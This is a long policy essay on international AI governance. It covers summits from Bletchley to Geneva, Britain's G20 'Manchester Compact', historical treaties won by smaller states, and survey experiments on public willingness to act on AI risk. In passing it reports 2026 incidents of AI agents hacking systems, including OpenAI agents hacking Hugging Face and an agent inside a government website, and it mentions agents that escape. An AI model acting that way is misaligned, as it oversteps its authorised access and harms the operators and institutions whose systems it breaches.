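The appeal and the new channel may be connected. The appeal came out the week world leaders met in New York, so American and Chinese officials must have known about it. Its signatories also asked for shared reports of serious incidents, and the channel is for handling incidents.

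Coincidence is more likely. Two rival governments usually need weeks or months to prepare an agreement like this. Both also had their own reasons to act after the summer's hacking incidents. That week, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so he was unlikely to follow an international appeal.

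The signatories had asked for incident reporting among governments generally, but the United States and China agreed on a version only for themselves. Their channel does not by itself give the Australian government any right to hear about an AI agent inside one of its own websites. It would be better evidence of the appeal's influence if a negotiator had credited it, or if a rule gave other countries access to the incident reports.

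### The summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Countries outside the United States and China have hosted every summit in the main international series on AI.

| Summit | Main promise | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | States would build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks | Any limit on what companies could develop |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies made voluntary safety commitments for frontier AI | Outside enforcement |
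| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries signed a declaration of principles on AI | The signatures of the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | States endorsed non-binding aims, mostly about spreading AI's benefits | New safety duties for developers |
| Geneva, planned for 2027 | None yet | |

The Bletchley summit was a diplomatic success for Britain. The United States, China and the EU signed the same declaration, and the American commerce secretary and a Chinese vice-minister both called for cooperation from the same stage. According to the Atlantic Council's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey also took part, although most participants from outside government came from Europe and the United States. The summit also led to Britain's testing institute and the International AI Safety Report,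 both of which have lasted.

The Seoul summit is the best evidence that a summit can change what companies do. Sixteen companies promised there to publish policies on how they would recognise and respond to severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline for the Paris summit. The promise probably made these three American companies publish sooner. However, the companies set their own thresholds, and OpenAI's policy did not prevent its agents from hacking Hugging Face.

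The political mood had changed by the Paris summit. US Vice President J. D. Vance warned against regulation that could hold AI back, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Macron spoke of investing €109 billion in AI, and von der Leyen announced plans for €200 billion. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned.

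Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe a wider turn that year from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. They suggest that rapid technical progress may have caused this by making governments want a share of the gains. The change of government in Washington must have mattered too. President Biden had signed an order on safe AI in the same week as the Bletchley summit, so Britain was asking the United States for something it already wanted. The hosts of these summits seem to have achieved most when the American government shared their aims.

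By autumn 2026, the hacking incidents had made governments interested in safety again. The organisers in Geneva may therefore get promises more easily than the hosts in New Delhi did, but they still need companies, the United States and China to keep those promises.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham hopes to get such promises from the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. He wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

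The first three of these are close to what the signatories of the September appeal wanted. Burnham is also offering other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would give them some of the testing capacity the signatories asked for. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

A G20 agreement would bind the two superpowers politically, if both accepted it. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays a Politico analysis in which a senior figure familiar with the British discussions says Britain must build something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what form the compact would take. Britain will probably avoid any big step in Miami, where it takes over the G20 presidency from Trump, and start with private talks.

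A coalition of willing governments could go ahead without the United States, but it would be missing the same governments as the September appeal. Burnham may have allies in the industry. In a November essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed principles for AI laws that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If several American companies asked for the compact, Trump might find it harder to dismiss as a foreign scheme.

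The timetable is slow compared with the danger Burnham describes. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then. His own institute found that, by February 2026, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling in under five months. Even at one doubling every five months, AI could complete tasks about five times as long by the time the leaders meet to sign.

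## Historical cases: what smaller states achieved on weapons and climate

Countries without a dangerous technology have often tried to restrain those that have it. In five well-known attempts since the 1950s, smaller states and campaigners usually got new wording into international law. They less often changed what the most powerful countries did, and mostly when those countries had their own reasons to agree. These cases are evidence about whether smaller states are powerless, although in the Irish case politicians also argued over whether their country was too small to try.

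### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, thought each additional nuclear power would make a world war more likely. Disarmament talks were deadlocked, so he proposed a smaller step, in which countries with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others and countries without them would not build any.

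Ireland had little to bargain with except its vote in the UN General Assembly and its reputation as a neutral country. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, which draws on Irish government documents, describes strong opposition from NATO because the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its allies. In October 1958 Aiken withdrew his draft resolution and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which said that more nuclear-armed states would endanger peace. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained.

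O'Driscoll's *A real bell ringer in international politics* (2025) reports that Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, acknowledged that Aiken's idea had "great appeal" and would be hard to oppose in public. Aiken won resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the United States fully supported him only after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. That year the General Assembly approved a third resolution by acclamation, which let the Irish get around French objections. The Irish Times' *Disarmament discussions* explains that this resolution called for a treaty based on the exchange Aiken had proposed.

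Some Irish politicians had wanted Aiken to stop. Opposition members thought Ireland had very little influence. They said that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers, and that Aiken would turn Ireland's friends into enemies. Seán Lemass, the new prime minister, defended Aiken in parliament in 1959, but Lemass's own deputy attacked the plan in January 1961. A government that agreed with these critics would have given up well before Kennedy took office.

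The critics were right that the great powers would decide the details. Ireland left the drafting to a committee in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, identifies a bargain between the two as the decisive step. The Soviet Union feared that a planned NATO nuclear fleet would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, worried both superpowers. By the end of 1966 the Soviet Union had accepted that American weapons could stay in allied countries under American control, and the United States had given up the fleet. McDonnell calls the resulting treaty "a conspiracy of sorts" to keep the bomb from other countries, including the superpowers' own allies.

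In 1968, Ireland became the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty did much less to restrain the superpowers. According to *The Strength of Our Weakness* (Betre and Mian, 2026), pressure from non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, was instrumental in adding Article VI. The article commits all members to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline, and the number of warheads worldwide kept growing until the mid-1980s.

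Historians disagree about why the superpowers agreed. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two colluded to share the burden of stopping other countries from getting the bomb (discussed in Maddux and Macdonald, 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). In the same forum, historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing balance between the two arsenals. On either account, the superpowers would probably have wanted a treaty without Ireland. Ireland probably made them discuss one sooner and supplied its central bargain, but nobody can say how many years it saved. American pressure and promises of protection also help explain why more countries did not build the bomb.

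### The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew later died. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, Japanese inspectors then found contaminated tuna, which caused a national panic and started an anti-nuclear movement led by housewives. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru of India called for an end to all tests.

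Declassified documents show that American leaders privately worried about foreign opinion. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote President Eisenhower complaining that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the United States could lose Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies if it took no steps towards arms control. He asked whether better nuclear weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". These remarks are good evidence that foreign pressure mattered, because neither man was trying to please campaigners. But the Americans also hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

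The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They disagreed mainly over how to detect cheating. New American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than scientists had thought. The data were wrong, but the work was so secret that it took years to find the error. In the meantime, American officials demanded more inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed.

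In 1962, eight non-aligned countries proposed a compromise in which each country would run its own observation posts. The Soviet delegate accepted the principle, according to records of the ENDC, the disarmament committee in Geneva. At a later meeting, another delegate doubted that the Soviet Union had ever shown willingness to act on the plan. According to an Indian government document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, both sides had accepted the plan as a basis for negotiations, but there had been no progress. Kennedy would consider five or six inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

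The three governments solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Ending their atmospheric tests was a major success for public health, but the three countries moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

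Wittner argues in *Looking Back* that public concern was a key factor behind the 1958 pause. He also describes how Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner, met Khrushchev twice on Kennedy's behalf and helped write the speech that restarted the talks in 1963. Cousins had influence that foreign protesters lacked, because he could visit the White House and the fallout was also harming American voters. Burr and Montford focus more on the superpowers' motives, especially fear of Chinese and West German nuclear weapons and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. These motives might have produced some agreement anyway, but public anger over fallout better explains why the governments settled for a ban on the tests that spread it.

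France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban. Burr and Montford count 50 French tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific and 22 Chinese ones after China's first. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France ignored the court's interim order to avoid tests that spread fallout over the two countries, but in 1974 it announced that it would test only underground. China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. Higuchi notes that no country that has declared itself a nuclear power since then has tested in the atmosphere. The ban therefore seems to have influenced countries that never signed it, though it took 17 years for their atmospheric tests to end, and they too could still test underground.

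### The 1997 landmine convention

Anti-personnel mines can kill farmers and children decades after a war ends. Six non-governmental organisations began an international campaign against them in 1992. Governments first discussed the problem in UN talks that required consensus, so any military power could block a ban. The talks ended in May 1996 with limited restrictions.

That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Canada and its partners negotiated outside the UN talks with governments that already supported a ban, and their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and did not sign when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the convention. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

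The convention's short text bans members from ever using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which other members can extend, to clear their minefields. They must also report their progress every year. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half in the convention's first fifteen years, partly because of demining.

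The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the convention also changed the behaviour of countries outside it. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the convention existed, and had other weapons that could serve much of the same purpose. Governments that felt more threatened have shown less restraint. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, Ukraine received some from the United States in 2024, and five members that border Russia gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the convention.

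Canada made more difference to the landmine ban than Ireland had made to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN talks had just failed to produce a ban, and no superpower wanted one, so a complete ban in 1997 would have been very unlikely without Axworthy's invitation. However, some signatories had already given up mines and would not have gone back to them even without the treaty.

### The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

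Many governments had lost patience with Article VI by the 2010s. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, and campaigners hoped to repeat the success of the landmine convention. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

Betre and Mian trace the 2017 treaty back to a 1955 conference of 29 Asian and African countries in Bandung, Indonesia, which called for a ban on making, testing and using nuclear weapons. Sri Lanka's prime minister, John Kotelawala, spoke there of "the strength of our weakness", meaning that unarmed countries could mediate between armed ones. In 1994 non-aligned countries got the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons were legal. The court answered in 1996 that using them would generally be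 illegal, but that no treaty or custom banned them completely. The 2017 treaty was an attempt to establish a complete ban.

By November 2025, 99 countries, a majority of the world's states, had signed or acceded to the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Norway, which hosted the first of the conferences, stayed out along with the rest of NATO. Mian co-chairs the treaty's scientific advisory group, so he has reason to stress its successes, but he and Betre acknowledge that the nuclear-armed states are still modernising and expanding their arsenals.

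No nuclear-armed state is known to have given up a weapon because of the treaty. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, though several had such policies before 2017. Supporters expect the ban to make nuclear weapons less respectable over several decades. They have some reason for hope, because France and China eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere, but both countries could do that and still keep their nuclear weapons.

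### Small islands and the 1.5°C aim

Small island states produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, and rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. Before the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, their alliance demanded that governments limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, while larger countries preferred 2°C. The islands obtained a formal review of the evidence, which concluded in 2015 that 2°C could not be considered safe.

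At the Paris summit that December, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a coalition of rich and poor countries that eventually included the United States. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In return, the islands accepted an American demand that the accompanying decision rule out the agreement's article on climate damage as a basis for liability or compensation.

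The United States and China both joined the Paris Agreement, which was easier because each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left under President Trump in 2020, later rejoined, and left again in January 2026. World emissions have continued to rise, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

Even so, the 1.5°C aim had practical effects. Governments asked the UN's climate science panel what meeting that aim would require, and the panel reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to net zero around 2050. Many countries and companies then adopted that date as a target. In 2025, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the agreement's primary temperature goal. It is hard to tell how much these steps have reduced emissions, because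 solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in the same years.

The United States and China had announced a joint climate plan in 2014, so countries would probably have reached the Paris Agreement without the island states. The agreement would probably not have mentioned 1.5°C so prominently, though.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Who started it | Method | Did the superpowers join? | What changed in conduct | What would probably have happened anyway |
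|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ireland | Yearly UN resolutions | The United States and the Soviet Union, yes; China in 1992 | Few new nuclear powers, but larger superpower arsenals | A similar treaty, perhaps later |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Japanese and other protesters, India | Public anger, pressure from allies | The United States and the Soviet Union, yes; China, no | Tests moved underground | Perhaps some agreement, with less focus on fallout |
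| Landmine convention, 1997 | Campaigners, then Canada | Negotiations among willing states | No | Members destroyed their mines, and some others used fewer | Limited restrictions, no complete ban |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Austria, Mexico and other states, campaigners | A majority vote, moral pressure | No | No known disarmament | The same arsenals |
| 1.5°C aim, 2015 | Small island states | Scientific review, a broad coalition | Yes, but the United States left | More net-zero targets, uncertain effect on emissions | A climate agreement with a weaker aim |

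### When new wording changes behaviour

McDonnell studied three American attempts to cooperate with the Soviet Union on nuclear risks. He concludes that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage, leaders are thinking years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but his conclusions help explain the results above.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, but neither wanted to disarm, since each feared that the other would keep some weapons. A halt to frontier AI development raises the same problem, because the United States and China would each fear that the other would continue. They have a clearer common interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, or in warning each other about AI agents that escape.

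This could be bad for middle powers, because the United States and China might find it easiest to sign an AI treaty that stops all other countries from developing frontier AI. Such a treaty could restrain France and India, which want sovereign AI, more than it restrains OpenAI.

The rules that worked best also tended to be easy to check. Fallout crosses borders, so a country can detect another's atmospheric test with instruments at home. Landmine stocks can be counted before they are destroyed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors examine nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. The treaty's Article VI does not say how many warheads a country must give up or by when, so it is much harder to prove that a superpower has broken it.

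A requirement to test AI models before release is easier to check than a ban on training, because releases are public. But a company could still use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

Countries that never signed a treaty changed their behaviour mainly when they had an acceptable substitute. France could test nuclear weapons underground, and the United States could defend most positions without anti-personnel mines. Nuclear-armed states see no substitute for nuclear weapons, and the 2017 treaty banning them has not changed those states' behaviour. For the same reason, AI companies are more likely to accept tests of their systems than a halt to development.

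McDonnell also advises governments to involve few countries and negotiate in private. Aiken did nearly the opposite, and the treaty he wanted was still agreed. His public campaign made the subject hard for the superpowers to ignore, and he then left most of the bargaining to them. Smaller states might do the same with AI, but a treaty negotiated mostly by the United States and China would probably favour those two countries.

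### Limits of the comparison

Five famous cases can't show how often campaigns by smaller states succeed, because people remember successful campaigns better than failed ones. In 1957 Aiken proposed that foreign forces withdraw from central Europe, which provoked American hostility and achieved little else. The eight-country compromise on nuclear tests is also mostly forgotten. Another record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that non-aligned delegates failed to agree on a joint position on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Egypt wanted to remain free to speak for itself. Many smaller campaigns have presumably left even fewer traces.

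AI is also developing faster than diplomacy usually moves. Almost ten years passed between Aiken's first speech on the subject and the signing of the treaty. If an AI treaty took as long from the September 2026 appeal, it would be ready in 2036, years after the disaster that Jacob Coxon fears. Canada went from Axworthy's invitation to a signed convention in only 14 months, but it did so by going ahead without the superpowers. A similar AI agreement would not bind the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

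Governments owned their nuclear weapons and could order their own scientists to stop testing, but frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies that expect to earn enormous sums from it and can lobby against restrictions. The US government can still give these companies orders, as it did in June 2026, but it would have to overcome their opposition as well as its own fear of China.

AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce and to hide. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours, and it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the computers are training a dangerous system or running a chatbot. Inspectors could count large data centres and advanced chips, since relatively few companies make the chips, but they would still need access to the computers to find out what they were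 being used for.

Photographs of injured people made the harm from fallout and landmines easy to see. The worst predicted harm from AI has not happened, and the hacking incidents of 2026 do not show the danger of AI as vividly as pictures of contaminated fishermen showed the danger of fallout.

### Differences that help smaller states

Some of these differences give smaller states more influence than Ireland had in 1958. AI companies want customers all over the world, so a smaller state can restrict access to its market, as Ireland's data protection regulator did when it held up Google's Bard. Aiken had no such power over the superpowers, because they didn't sell nuclear weapons to Irish customers.

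Frontier AI developers also depend on foreign suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML. The early American nuclear programme bought uranium from foreign suppliers including Canada. In 1965 Canada limited its uranium exports to peaceful uses. The limit made little difference to American weapons, because the United States had decided in 1959 not to renew its Canadian contracts and had enough uranium from its own mines. Chipmaking machines are much harder to replace than uranium, but the Canadian example suggests that a supplier has to set its conditions while the buyer still needs it.

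None of the smaller states in the five cases tried to get their way mainly by closing a large market or cutting off an essential supply. Europe, Taiwan or South Korea may therefore be able to achieve more on AI than these cases suggest, if they are willing to accept the consequences. The cases are a better guide for countries like Kenya, which have to rely on UN votes and coalitions.

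## Experiments and records of participation: does feeling powerless keep people out of politics?

Some Irish politicians told Frank Aiken that a tiny country should leave nuclear weapons to the great powers. A Norwegian or Kenyan who thinks the same about AI may not bother to write to a politician, sign a petition or join a march. Research on health, protest and climate change suggests that people who feel powerless are somewhat less likely to act, with plenty of exceptions. The link is unproven for AI risk, because most experiments have tested which warnings influence people without measuring how powerful they feel.

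### What people do with a frightening warning

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, published an influential theory of how people respond to warnings, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether they could do it themselves (self-efficacy). If they think the answer to both is yes, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise, they try to deal with their fear, perhaps by avoiding the news or deciding that the experts are exaggerating.

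Suppose a woman in Oslo reads Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction. She knows how to write to her member of parliament, so her self-efficacy is high. But she will doubt that a letter would help if she thinks politicians ignore letters, Norway cannot influence American companies, or no government can stop AI. If she doubts it, Witte's model predicts that a more frightening article would make her more likely to look away.

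Witte had health campaigns in mind, where the person who acts usually benefits, as when a smoker protects his lungs by quitting. But the woman in Oslo gets almost nothing from her one letter, even if ten thousand would change Norwegian policy, so she also has to believe that other people will write.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines many others to estimate an average effect. It covered 127 articles, mostly on health, with about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the messages recommended by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen a frightening message would be closer to the recommendation than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the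 messages had no effect.

Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they also told people that they could do something useful, and still had an effect of 0.21 when they did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which these messages backfired, which counts against the prediction about the woman in Oslo.

*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter review, gives Witte's theory more support. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong (by 0.71). Only six studies qualified, so these figures are much less certain than those from the larger review.

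Research on protest is closer to the case of AI. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined studies of why people join collective action. The belief that the group could succeed had a correlation of 0.34 with action, which means it accounts statistically for about 12% of the differences in action. A sense of injustice (0.35) and identification with the group (0.38) had similar correlations. Some of the studies were experiments, so part of the relationship is probably causal, but many measured belief and action in the same questionnaire, and often people reported only that they intended to protest.

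Other studies found the opposite pattern. In 2016 Cantoni, Yang and colleagues surveyed students in Hong Kong before an annual pro-democracy march and told a random subset of them how many other students planned to attend. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves. They seem to have reasoned that the march would probably succeed without them, as a Canadian minister might about joining a coalition. The resulting paper, *Protests as Strategic Games*, suggests that confidence in the group can also keep people at home.

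*Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) studied Muslims in India and Britain, and German students who opposed tuition fees. People who thought their group could succeed were more willing to join ordinary protests. Those who thought it could not were more supportive of violence and other extreme methods, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to lose. Some people who feel powerless therefore leave conventional politics without becoming passive.

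A large Facebook trial is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly need to see others acting. *Tell don’t ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes how the climate group Extinction Rebellion showed one of several versions of an advertisement to each of more than 350,000 users in three British cities in the week before a local talk. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, images of climate damage worked better than images of protest, although a crowd ought to suggest that success is possible. Blunt exhortations also worked better than polite requests. But clicking on an advertisement takes far less commitment than going to the talk.

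### "Our country is too small to matter"

People in small countries often hear that their emissions make no difference to the climate, and some British commentators make a similar argument about AI. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) warns that policies to limit AI development could make Britain's voice "irrelevant in DC and San Francisco", where others are deciding AI's future. It recommends that the government focus on sharing the economic gains and protecting workers.

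There is good evidence that this kind of message can discourage individuals. In *Climate Change Helplessness* (Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum, 2017), people asked to read that their personal energy use made no meaningful difference to the climate felt less moral obligation to save energy and had weaker intentions to do so. In another experiment, people who read such a message reported using more energy a week later. A defeatist article about AI might affect its readers in a similar way, but these experiments concerned the small effect of one household rather than one country, and they looked at saving energy rather than political action.

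Support for national policy seems harder to weaken. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined opinion in 26 countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) ran experiments in the United States and China and concluded that other countries' broken promises are unlikely to undermine support for the Paris Agreement. Their participants, though, lived in the two largest emitters and, unlike New Zealanders, could reasonably think that their own country's emissions mattered whatever others did.

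These experiments also changed people's beliefs about how other countries behave, which are different from the belief that one's own country is too small to matter. A Norwegian might believe that every other country is doing its part and still think that Norway's contribution makes no difference.

People also tend to be too pessimistic about each other. In a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), 69% said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, but people guessed on average that only 43% of others in their country would. People who gave higher guesses were more willing to contribute themselves. CISL, a Cambridge University institute, also says in *Restoring Human Progress* (2026) that many people in the G7 countries care about the climate but are losing confidence in progress.

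The argument about size may do more damage in AI policy than in climate policy. Someone who thinks Norway's emissions are irrelevant can still support wind farms because they bring cleaner air or jobs. A demand that OpenAI slow down has few local benefits, so if it fails, Norwegians have gained almost nothing from making it. Rules on AI in Norwegian schools, however, would be worth having even if they had no influence on AI companies in California.

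### Which warnings about AI make people act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and released the results in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage reportedly scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

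The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the most effective one. If so, the 14 for extinction risk does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act on it, or that reading about it made anyone less willing to act than before.

People may not act on the harm that worries them most. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) infers that these weapons are also the most likely to cause protests. But in the trial, people were more willing to act on the environment.

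The trial probably cannot show whether extinction came last because people feel powerless to prevent it. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors finance research, Social Change Lab planned to measure people's intentions and actions such as signing a petition, but did not mention measuring their sense of power. Anger was reportedly the strongest emotional predictor of action, and people can more easily get angry about a data centre's water use than about a disaster that has no victims yet.

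Some people also don't believe the warning. A reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that they would never join a movement focused only on extinction, because they think the arguments for extinction risk are wrong, but would join one about the harms AI is causing now. This person would score low on willingness to act against extinction because they reject those arguments, not because they feel powerless.

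Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the consultancy Blue State. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

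This method ranks messages against each other. It had no comparison group that saw no message, so it does not show whether any of the 18 made people more likely to act. Participants also did not have to sign or send anything. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. All three explanations are plausible, but the test does not distinguish them from each other or from a feeling of powerlessness.

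A more useful hint comes from their focus groups, where participants cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Retraining was something they could do that was not political, so a campaign that told them only that they could protect themselves might lead them to retrain rather than vote.

### Fear, hope and confidence in solutions

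The AI experiment that comes closest to testing Witte's theory is in an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk the highest score, compared with 2% of the control group. This article also had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

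Johanna also asked how effective people thought AI regulation would be, which is a measure of response efficacy. The hopeful article made people think regulation would be more effective, and people who thought so supported it more, which fits Witte's theory. The frightening article offered no solutions, but instead of turning away, its readers became more supportive of regulation and a pause, and slightly more likely to say that they would look for information or talk about the risks. These results resemble those of the larger review of fear appeals, in which efficacy helped but fear also worked alone.

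The dissertation has limits, several of which it acknowledges. It tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and each emotion had only one article, so the articles may have differed in other ways that mattered. The participants were also Americans judging an American regulator. A Kenyan might agree that a US agency would be effective but have no way to get one created.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) uses "efficacy" in a quite different sense. It reports two experiments by researchers at three American universities, in which participants saw messages saying that scientists agree about AI's benefits to society. The messages made people perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were linked in turn to support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

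The researchers also considered how well people thought scientists could work together. The message worked mainly by changing beliefs among people who doubted this, and mainly through hope among those who were confident. Doubt therefore did not stop the message from working. But the study looked at confidence in scientists rather than in oneself or one's country, and the action was support for more AI research, so it provides little evidence about whether people who feel powerless would campaign to restrain OpenAI.

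### An experiment with a real petition

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about AI, automation and jobs, or to read no statement. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

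| Statement | Change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene | Change in the share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want government action but less likely to sign anything, so wanting a policy is separate from campaigning for it. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action the most, but it did not get more people to sign.

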